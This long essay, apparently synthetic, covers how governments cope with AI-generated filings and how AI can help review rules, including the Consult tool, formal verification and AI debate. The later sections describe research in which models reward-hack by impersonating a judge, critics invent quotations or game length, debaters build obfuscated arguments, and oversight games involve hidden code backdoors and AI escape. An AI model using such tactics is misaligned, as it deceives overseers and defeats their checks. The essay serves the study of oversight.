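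Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a similar problem by accident when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and the supposed senders did not know what the replies were about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. California has since passed a law that excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have a right to take part in public meetings or request records, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). In a statement from his office, the bill's sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, presented it as a response to mass emails. But a person who hires a company to send emails is still a person, so the law does not remove the need to check whether the named senders agreed.

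AI makes mass comments harder to sort even when everyone involved is honest. Staff can group 10,000 identical letters in moments, but letters that make the same point in different words have to be grouped by meaning. Software can do this, with the same risk of losing a useful comment as any AI summary.

### Eighty-two million amendments

In September 2015, Italy's Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would have sharply reduced its powers. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, tried to stop the bill by submitting about 82 million amendments. He generated them with software that varied the wording and punctuation. Reading them at one per second, without stopping, would have taken more than two and a half years.

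Pietro Grasso, the Senate's president, threw out tens of millions of the amendments at once, and nobody read them, because examining them would have brought the chamber to a halt. The Senate passed the reform in October, and voters rejected it in a referendum the following year.

A large volume of text overloads a checking body only if someone has to read each item. Grasso could rule on the amendments as a group because they had one author, one obvious purpose and hardly any differences between them. Authorities in Germany and Japan have likewise dismissed consultation responses in batches, and Schmitz and colleagues judge that this seems to have worked. It kept the workload down, but the authorities would have to read the dismissed responses to know whether any contained a good point.

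German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, can't do the same, because each claim concerns a different person's money. Some of them attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some letters they receive run to more than 4,000 pages. In the 84 cases they studied, Schmitz and colleagues found the worst strain in services like these, where a successful claim is valuable to the person making it or the law requires staff to process each one. These services had relied on the difficulty of applying to limit the number of claims.

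Legislatures can face a similar problem. The lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives are reportedly swamped with AI-generated bills full of errors (Moon, 2026, *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*). They can't reject the bills in bulk as Grasso did, because the members who submit them are entitled to the lawyers' help. Correcting a bad draft may also take longer than writing a bill from a one-page description of what the member wants.

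| What arrives | Does someone have to deal with each item? | Main danger from a larger volume |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Yes | Delay, or less attention to each case |
| Appeal over benefits or public records | Yes | Delay, or a missed point in a long appeal |
| Comment on a proposed rule | No, only each significant point | A useful comment is lost among the rest |
| Email to an elected board | No | Members mistake a paid campaign for public opinion |
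| Amendment to a bill | Usually, unless the presiding officer can reject amendments in bulk | Delay, or the loss of serious amendments |

### Filings that are themselves checks

Many of the filings that strain these institutions exist to hold a government to account. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals when a public body refuses someone environmental records. In 2026 the office stopped accepting appeals by email, leaving only a web form or post, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). One official wrote that appeals "can be so lengthy you are at risk of missing something". Another admitted that the office had not yet seen many such appeals but expected them, and a third worried that the change would shut some people out.

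The official worries about length because longer appeals are harder to check. If an appeal makes one good argument on page 3 and follows it with 40 pages of weak ones, the person who wrote it is worse off for having used AI, and so is the public if the records stay secret. But a rule that blocks appeals altogether protects the body that refused the records, even when it was wrong to refuse them. The same is true of lawsuits. A civil rights complaint takes up a judge's time, but it may be the only examination a police department's conduct ever gets.

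Shah and Levy fear that plaintiffs with AI could file suits against the federal government, particularly over immigration and benefits, faster than agencies can answer them. *The New Pro Se* casts some doubt on this, finding that the pro se share fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration cases and by 2.3 points in Social Security cases. The danger is more plausible in civil rights cases, where the share rose from 28% to 36%, though many of those suits are against employers or local officials rather than federal agencies.

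An overloaded office can also stop giving every item equal attention. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from a British charity that builds tools for dealing with government, notes that the UK's information regulator ranks complaints about records requests by their benefit to the public. The British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among applications that score above a certain level, so reviewers don't have to decide which of two good proposals is slightly better. A lottery suits grants, where most good applicants will get nothing anyway, but it would be unacceptable for benefit claims because the law entitles everyone who qualifies to be paid.

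Publishing the answer to a records request can make later requests for the same document unnecessary. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes records requests and their answers. If 500 people ask chatbots to request the same inspection report, an agency could have 500 letters to process, but if the first answer is public, the other 499 people can read it instead. Publishing answers works for documents that many people want, but it would not help a German court with 500 benefit claims, since each depends on the claimant's own income and circumstances.

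## What AI does for the reviewer

The chatbots that help 500 people write to an agency can also help the agency read their letters. Checkers can use the same models as drafters, so anyone who thinks AI favors drafters has to explain why it would help checkers less. Much of checking is reading, comparing and searching, which AI does quickly and without getting tired. An office that could once examine only a sample of a long document could have AI examine all of it. One serious defect can be enough to stop a rule, so a critic may need only software to find likely defects and a person to confirm them.

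Overseers can also test an AI system once and rely on the result for many decisions, as Caputo points out. He would require a new procedure when an update changes the system enough to effectively amend the rule the system applies.

AI helps reviewers most when they have something definite to compare the text with, and less in other kinds of review.

### Showing what a bill changes

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, said that a single line in a bill reading "strike this" could remove 100 pages of current law (Roll Call, *Confused by Congress bills?*, 2019). House rules call for documents that show how a bill changes current law and how it differs from the version a committee approved (Gullickson, *Comparative Print Project*, 2018).

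Ordinary comparison software handles simple edits, but it often fails when someone has moved a passage or folded one bill into another, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021). The House therefore built its own tools, which use language processing to work out how an amendment changes the text of a law. All House staff can now compare two versions of a bill. More than 400 also have access to the edition that shows changes to current law, which requires an online course, and more than 70 Senate staff are testing it, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). The clerk reports positive feedback from users but no error rates.

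For the earlier bill that replaces "and" with "or" in section 14(b), the tool would print the section with the change marked. The reader would no longer have to look up the old law, but would still have to notice that many more firms could now claim the subsidy. The tool would help even less with the tax break that only one refinery could use, since marking its words as new doesn't show who benefits. The Library of Congress is testing a separate program that finds bills with similar text, which might help trace a clause that a lobbyist has given to several legislators.

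### Sorting fifty thousand responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. For each question, Consult proposes a list of common themes in the responses. Officials edit the list, and a language model then marks which themes each response mentions. Officials can see how often each theme came up and open the original responses.

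In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Sorting them by hand would have taken weeks. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread them all. Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

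*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that the government spends an estimated £20 million a year on this work, and that initial tests suggested Consult could do it 400 times more cheaply. Even if the real saving is a tenth of that, AI has made this kind of reading much faster.

In a larger trial, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. Reviewers saw each response with the themes Consult had chosen and could add or remove themes by ticking boxes. In the main part of the trial, reviewers kept Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. Consult's average score was 0.816 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing themes. For example, if Consult picked themes A and B and the reviewer added C, the score for that response was 0.8.

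Consult was good at showing which concerns were most common. When the evaluators ranked the common themes by frequency, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place on average. Only four of 140 themes moved more than two places.

The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they could clearly notice omissions. They had a short response and the full list of themes on one screen, so a missing tick was easy to see, unlike a precedent missing from a brief.

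A theme missing from the list is harder to deal with. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, as raising a substantive point that no theme covered. The evaluators took this low figure as a sign that the list was complete enough, and their ranking test excluded themes that came up in fewer than 5% of responses. That makes sense for learning what most people care about, but a US agency has to answer a significant objection even if only one engineer raises it.

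Consult also could not choose "none of the above" itself. The UK government plans to use it on major consultations without officials reading every response, according to the technology department (DSIT) press release *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. If it does, nobody will pick out the unusual responses unless officials look for them, perhaps by reading the responses Consult gave no theme and a random sample of the rest.

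### When the AI answers first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It makes the benefits trial hard to interpret, because reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. A reviewer who kept Consult's answer may have agreed with it or may only have found it plausible.

The Incubator for AI emphasizes that Consult's answers were closer to the reviewers' than two reviewers' answers were to each other. Single reviewers left Consult's answer unchanged for 73% of responses, while in a separate part of the trial, pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. But the pairs had also started from Consult's answers, which can make Consult look more reliable than either reviewer even if its answers were poor. If two people independently change 27% of the same set of answers and never make the same change, each will match the original 73%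 of the time, but they will match each other only 53% of the time.

The actual figure of 65% suggests that reviewers often agreed on which answers to change, so they were probably not correcting at random. They also spent longer on longer responses. Responses reviewed in 5 to 10 seconds averaged 21 words, and those that took over a minute to review averaged 70. The median review took 19 seconds.

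The results of a smaller test, on responses from a campaign website, are harder to interpret. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two groups of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluators describe this as a marked improvement. Officials may have improved the themes between the rounds, but the new reviewers may also have corrected less. Either change could raise the score, because a mistake that a reviewer leaves in place counts as a correct answer.

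A better trial would have some reviewers choose themes without seeing the AI's answer. It could also include answers that the organizers know are wrong. If reviewers fixed 150 of 200 planted mistakes, the office would know that they catch about three-quarters of mistakes of that kind. The office could keep planting mistakes after the trial, since reviewers' attention may fade once they have seen the software get a thousand answers right.

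Even when the reviewer has automation bias, AI and a reviewer together can make fewer mistakes than a person working alone. If the AI makes 5 mistakes per 100 responses and the reviewer catches only 1, 4 remain, compared with 10 for the person alone. But when an office counts themes across 50,000 responses, different people's mistakes partly cancel out, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake throughout, which could push a whole theme down the ranking.

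### Contracts and whole codes

Contract review can also involve comparing a contract with a list of standard terms. An agency's lawyers may, for example, require suppliers to give 60 days' notice before ending a service. AI can find and quote the clauses that depart from those terms. Suppose this cuts a lawyer's review from two hours to 20 minutes. The lawyer saves that time only by trusting that the AI found every important departure, because reading the whole contract to check would use up almost all of the time saved.

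AI's rate of agreement with lawyers isn't enough to justify that trust. If the benchmark treats one lawyer's review as the answer key, a model loses points for finding a real problem the lawyer missed, but not for missing it too. A fairer comparison would have several lawyers examine every issue raised, without knowing whether a person or a model raised it. It would also count the time lawyers spend dismissing false alarms, since some models flag almost every contract.

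AI can also search a body of law too large for any team to read. DOGE's tool, for example, was meant to find federal regulations that go beyond what their statutes authorize. *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favors deregulation, welcomes this use of AI as a way to show agency staff where to look. It also warns that a court might strike down a rule over easily fixed mistakes, because agencies, unlike courts, usually can't withdraw and correct faulty reasoning once they publish it.

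Someone has to examine whatever such a search finds, and a backlog can form quickly, as it did in software security. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By May 22, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 1,726, or about 91%, were real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and the projects had adopted only 97 fixes.

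A legal search could produce a similar backlog. If it flagged 5,000 sections and a lawyer needed ten hours to settle each one, the work would take 25 lawyers about a year. An agency might then be tempted to act on the flags without settling them.

The effect of a review also depends on what the reviewer searches for. DOGE looked for rules that do more than Congress authorized. An outside group could use the same kind of software to look for duties that Congress imposed and an agency never carried out. Both searches could produce accurate lists, but the first would lead to fewer regulations and the second to more.

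### Sixty hours against two years

Cryptography offers the best evidence that AI can find what expert reviewers miss. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which confirms who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, who include Leo Ducas, meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology competition and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

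In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to organize the work. Earlier research had proved that an attack would be possible if somebody could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, and the model found a usable one.

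For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would need to be twice as long to give the intended security. The review found the flaw before anyone was using HAWK to protect real messages.

Comparing 60 hours with two years is a little unfair to the human reviewers, who had other work and other candidates to examine. Still, a non-specialist with AI found the attack that all of them had missed.

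Cryptography suits this kind of review unusually well because a successful attack is easy to recognize. HAWK's designers had estimated how much work it should take to recover a key, so an attack that takes much less work reveals a defect, no matter who finds it. The attack also runs entirely on a computer, so anyone can test it by generating a key, hiding it, and checking whether the program recovers it.

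A lawyer who suspects that a regulation conflicts with a statute can't confirm it by running a test on a computer. The agency will offer a different reading of the statute, and the question may remain open until a judge decides it.

The same project also produced an attack that researchers couldn't run. The model found a faster way to attack a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The weakened version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it would still require encrypting about 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could produce. The researchers could therefore check it only by following the argument. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers, who were not cryptography experts either, took nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

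Most legal analysis resembles the AES result more than the HAWK result, because a reader has to follow the argument and judge each step. Anthropic expects that human researchers may become the bottleneck even in cryptography, as models produce more results than people can study.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

*Formal verification* means proving that a program has a stated property. Software checks every step of the proof, as Lean did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

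The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can't rule out crashes on inputs it hasn't tried. The researchers turned each test into a precise claim that no input below a certain size would make the program crash. Claude then had to prove the claim.

Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, the proofs come to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs in the process. One bug, in a widely used library called libexpat, let certain inputs overflow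 the memory set aside for them.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines or trust Claude. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately, rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. For this kind of claim, AI reduces the effort of checking just as it reduces the effort of drafting.

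But a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers, such as telling every taxpayer they owe nothing. Proving that its answers are correct requires a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to test. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing good specifications becomes the bottleneck.

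The word "verified" can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for a set of simple coding tasks, using other researchers' method. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs came with a proof that referred to the separate statement of what the program should do, and 94.7% had no formal guarantee about their results. For those, the checker had confirmed more basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop.

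Suppose a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list. If the only guarantee being checked is that the answer is at least zero, a program that always returns zero passes. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof without a reference can still be useful, since a useful guarantee can be stated directly in the program. The method they tested also wasn't designed to produce proofs of that kind. They argue that a high acceptance rate doesn't show what the checker accepted.

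### Writing a statute as code

The same techniques can check a law if somebody first writes it as a program. Suppose a state enacts this benefit:

*A resident aged 67 or over whose income is below $30,000 a year receives $200 a month. The benefits office may waive the income limit in cases of undue hardship.*

The first sentence translates easily into code. A computer could then prove that nobody receives more than $200 a month and that every combination of age, residence and income leads to exactly one result. It could also search for odd effects, such as a person losing $2,400 a year in benefits when their income rises from $29,999 to $30,000. The legislature may have accepted that effect or overlooked it.

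Code is particularly useful for checking amendments. A reviewer can run the old law and the new one on the same million imaginary people and list everyone who gains or loses. This would expose some of the hidden provisions that a comparison of the wording would miss. For example, running the refinery tax break on a list of real refineries would show that only one benefits.

Other parts of a law are harder to specify.

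| Part of the law | What a computer can check |
|---|---|
| "Aged 67 or over", "$200 a month" | Whether the rule gives the right result in every case |
| Definitions and cross-references | Whether any are missing, circular or contradictory |
| "Resident" | Whether someone meets a stated test, such as 183 days a year in the state, but not whether they reported the days truthfully |
| "Undue hardship" | Little, until someone replaces it with a list of conditions |
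| The aim of reducing poverty among older people | Nothing from the text alone, because it depends on how people respond |

The legislature could make the fourth row easier to check by defining hardship as medical bills above $5,000, but that would change the law. A widow who had to replace a collapsed roof would no longer qualify, although she may be the kind of person the waiver was for. Legislators often choose vague words because they can't foresee every case, so a law that a computer can check completely may be a worse law.

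This limit also applies outside law. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) makes a similar point about TLA+, a language engineers use to describe complex systems. Engineers have to state a property before they can verify it, and TLA+ can't express some of the properties people care about.

Someone also has to establish that the code means the same as the statute. If the programmer reads "income" as income before tax and a court reads it as income after tax, many payments will be wrong even though every proof is valid. A legislature could avoid this by enacting the code itself, but most members couldn't read what they were voting on. They would depend on a plain-language explanation, which someone would have to check against the code.

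Formal methods work much better for tax schedules, benefit formulas and filing deadlines than for a standard such as "requisite to protect the public health". They can determine whether a formula meets its specification, which leaves lawyers more time for the parts that need judgment.

### When drafter and reviewer use the same model

If an agency uses the same model to draft a rule and to review it, the reviewers may miss the same mistakes the drafter missed. Suppose a draft contains 100 mistakes. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes, whatever the drafter's weaknesses, leaves 10. But if the shared model can't recognize 50 of them and catches 90% of the rest, 55 remain.

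Anthropic's work on cryptography contains an example of a shared blind spot. In early runs, Claude kept concluding that nobody could improve on the known attacks on AES, and it wrote in one message that "there's nothing easy to find". More copies would probably have given the same advice. The copies began searching properly only after a researcher told them that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and give up. The researcher had to intervene several more times before the model found the new attack.

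In the HAWK project, two copies of the same model considered the idea behind the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other kept working on it and eventually convinced the first. A second reading by the same model can therefore catch mistakes that come from chance or from giving up too early, but it is much less likely to correct a false belief that every copy holds.

For example, a model might treat the old text of a recently amended statute as current law. It would then rely on that text when drafting and approve it when reviewing.

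A proof checker works independently of the drafter's beliefs, but the specification it checks against may reflect them. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. Every finished program had a proof that referred to its specification, yet 11% of the programs in one set of tasks and 15% in another failed tests the system had not seen. One possible reason is that the model misunderstood a task in the same way when writing the specification and the program. The experiment can't rule out other causes, such as incomplete specifications.

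Reviewers can reduce the overlap by using a different company's model, but models trained on similar text may still make many of the same mistakes. Like a database lookup, running a formula on real cases or asking an engineer about a braking standard is safer because the result doesn't depend on the drafting model. A reviewer who reads the drafter's explanation before checking the draft may accept its assumptions, much as people may have accepted Consult's themes.

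An office can measure how much a second model adds by planting 100 flaws in old drafts and having both models look for them. If each model misses 10 and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one flaw should get past both. If eight get past both, the second model has found only two of the flaws the first one missed, and the office would probably gain more from a person who knows the subject.

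## Opposing parties and AI debaters as checkers

A reviewer can also get help from someone who wants the draft to fail. Courts depend on this. A judge who would never have noticed a missing procedural step can understand the problem once the other side's lawyer points it out.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not produce or fully evaluate unaided. One such method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way and rewarding each only for winning. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a particular setting.

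### A dispute about school bus brakes

Suppose an official has an hour to review a 300-page draft rule about school buses, and asks two AI systems whether the rule would let any bus go more than 10,000 miles without a brake inspection. Researchers usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. Alice says no and Bob says yes.

Bob points to section 7, which lets bus companies follow the manufacturer's inspection schedule, and names a manufacturer that recommends an inspection every 40,000 miles. Alice replies that section 12 limits every interval to 10,000 miles. Bob objects that section 12 covers only buses "owned by a school district", and that private contractors own many school buses. Alice answers that section 2 defines "owned" to include buses that a district hires. Bob says this definition applies only to the insurance requirements in section 9.

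The official can now settle the dispute by reading the first line of section 2. If it begins "For the purposes of section 9", Bob wins, and the official has found a gap in the rule after reading parts of three sections.

The exchange was short because it followed a single line of argument. The official can learn something about the whole rule from it only if both sides chose their best arguments. If Bob had not noticed that section 12 leaves out contractors' buses, Alice would have won and the gap would have remained. Debaters that are copies of one model may overlook the same things.

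The official must also be able to check the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin. The text of a rule is easy to show, but an agency's unpublished data may not be.

Their first experiment used evidence that nobody could fake. The judge was a program that classified a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

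### What a perfect debate could decide

In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder questions than the judge could alone. A judge who receives a proof from a single adviser can confirm answers to questions in NP, such as the budget puzzle. Irving and colleagues proved that debate extends this to a class called PSPACE. It contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

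Suppose, for example, that Alice says exactly 612,000 of the 1,048,576 comments on a rule oppose it, and Bob says this total is wrong. Alice must then say how many opposing comments are in each half of the pile, and her two numbers must add up to 612,000. If the total is false, at least one of the two numbers is false, and Bob picks that half. Alice divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single comment, and the judge reads it.

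*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any question debate can decide in its theoretical model, the number of points the judge has to check grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Doubling the length adds a fixed number of checks.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions at the end. Bob can win the dispute over the comments only because he has counted them and knows which half is wrong.

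### Errors that neither side can find

If Bob knew that Alice's total was wrong by one comment but not where the mistake was, he would have to guess in every round. His chance of reaching the right comment would be about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could create this situation on purpose. The researchers had people debate physics problems before human judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made them state explicit claims. Others used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater whenever it made a statement, so the opponent could later ask the copy what the phrase meant.

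They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which spread a false case over so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater uses the claim to support the answer, then repeats the process with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in 1,000, but neither debater needs to know which are false.

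Suppose an agency argues in 400 steps that a new railroad signal system can never send two trains onto the same track. An opponent knows that a similar system failed abroad, but can't say which step is wrong. If one step is faulty, a judge who checks ten at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it. An argument that fails only if at least 40 steps are wrong is safer to trust, because if it does fail, a judge who checks ten has about a 65% chance of finding a mistake.

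The judge can't simply side with the opponent, because a correct argument of 400 steps would look much the same. A dishonest opponent could say there must be a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checked would turn out to be right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough to search or would still hold if it contained a few mistakes. They thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. Experts often have good reason to be confident from long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check.

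Requiring the agency to write out its whole argument in steps that anyone can follow may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long even for an AI system to produce, although the system's own reasoning is short.

### Making the prover find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose rules under which Bob no longer has to find the faulty step. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way until they reach a question the judge can answer. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins.

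In the railroad example, Bob could give each of the 400 steps a 99% chance of being right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is 1.8%. To defend her conclusion, Alice has to show that Bob is too doubtful about particular steps. If her argument is false and she doesn't know where the mistake is, she can't tell which of his probabilities to dispute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument with about as much computing effort as Alice uses. An honest Alice can win too, but only if she can divide her claim into parts that she can solve and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The railroad argument is unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% makes a certain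 conclusion very unlikely, so Alice would lose even if every step were right. She would need a more stable argument, perhaps one based on many separate tests, none of them decisive.

Three members of the team found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability differently. The result still holds only if the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. Guarding against false arguments also means rejecting some true ones. A railroad regulator might gladly accept that, but a health agency in an epidemic might have only a fragile argument and no time to build a better one.

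### Experiments with AI critics

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about stories. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate did help in later studies where only the debaters could read the story, but that the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Reviewers of a regulation can usually read its text, so they are more like the judges who could read the story.

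Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge everything. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody criticizes it. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, though simpler instructions cut one of these gains to 7 points. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

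Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges did less checking after the critic objected and summarized the objection as if it were testimony. With only five pairs, this pattern could reflect general ability, since the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

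Most of the gain came from a single critique, and letting both sides reply added no measurable improvement. An office could therefore get much of the benefit of debate by asking one good critic for objections. But a critic of a computer program can often prove an objection immediately by supplying an input that makes the program fail. In the school bus dispute, by contrast, an official who read only Bob's first objection might have rejected the rule even if section 12 had covered every bus.

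The two sides could also resolve their disagreements together before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed explanation than to choose between two skilled opponents. But nobody will challenge a mistake that both sides accept.

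### When the debaters learn to fool the judge

An AI system that trains against a judge for a long time can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answers. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. Its rewards rose while its answers got worse, and the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

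Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The main benefit was that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters most for work without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop the training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, the critiques got longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long answers. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations, though letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

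Some of these tricks would be easy to stop in government. Ordinary software can confirm that every passage a critic quotes appears in the draft, and courts already limit the length of briefs. Misleading descriptions of real passages would be harder to catch.

### Experiments with human judges

People may respond to debate differently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Non-experts recruited online chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again.

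Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but people still did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores.

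Combining several people's answers worked better. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

Debate helped some AI judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. Carro and colleagues also started AI judges with true or false beliefs and let them deliberate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. An office that uses several AI reviewers therefore has a reason to choose different models and to collect each reviewer's answer before it sees the others'.

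### As the gap grows

Oversight gets harder as the system under review becomes more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They took their ratings of general ability from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

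The researchers had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
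| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 73% of the time. Success rates fall further when the system under review is even stronger.

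Debate looks best partly because a judge guessing at random would pick the right side half the time, but it also had a real advantage. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, the judge's ability made little difference.

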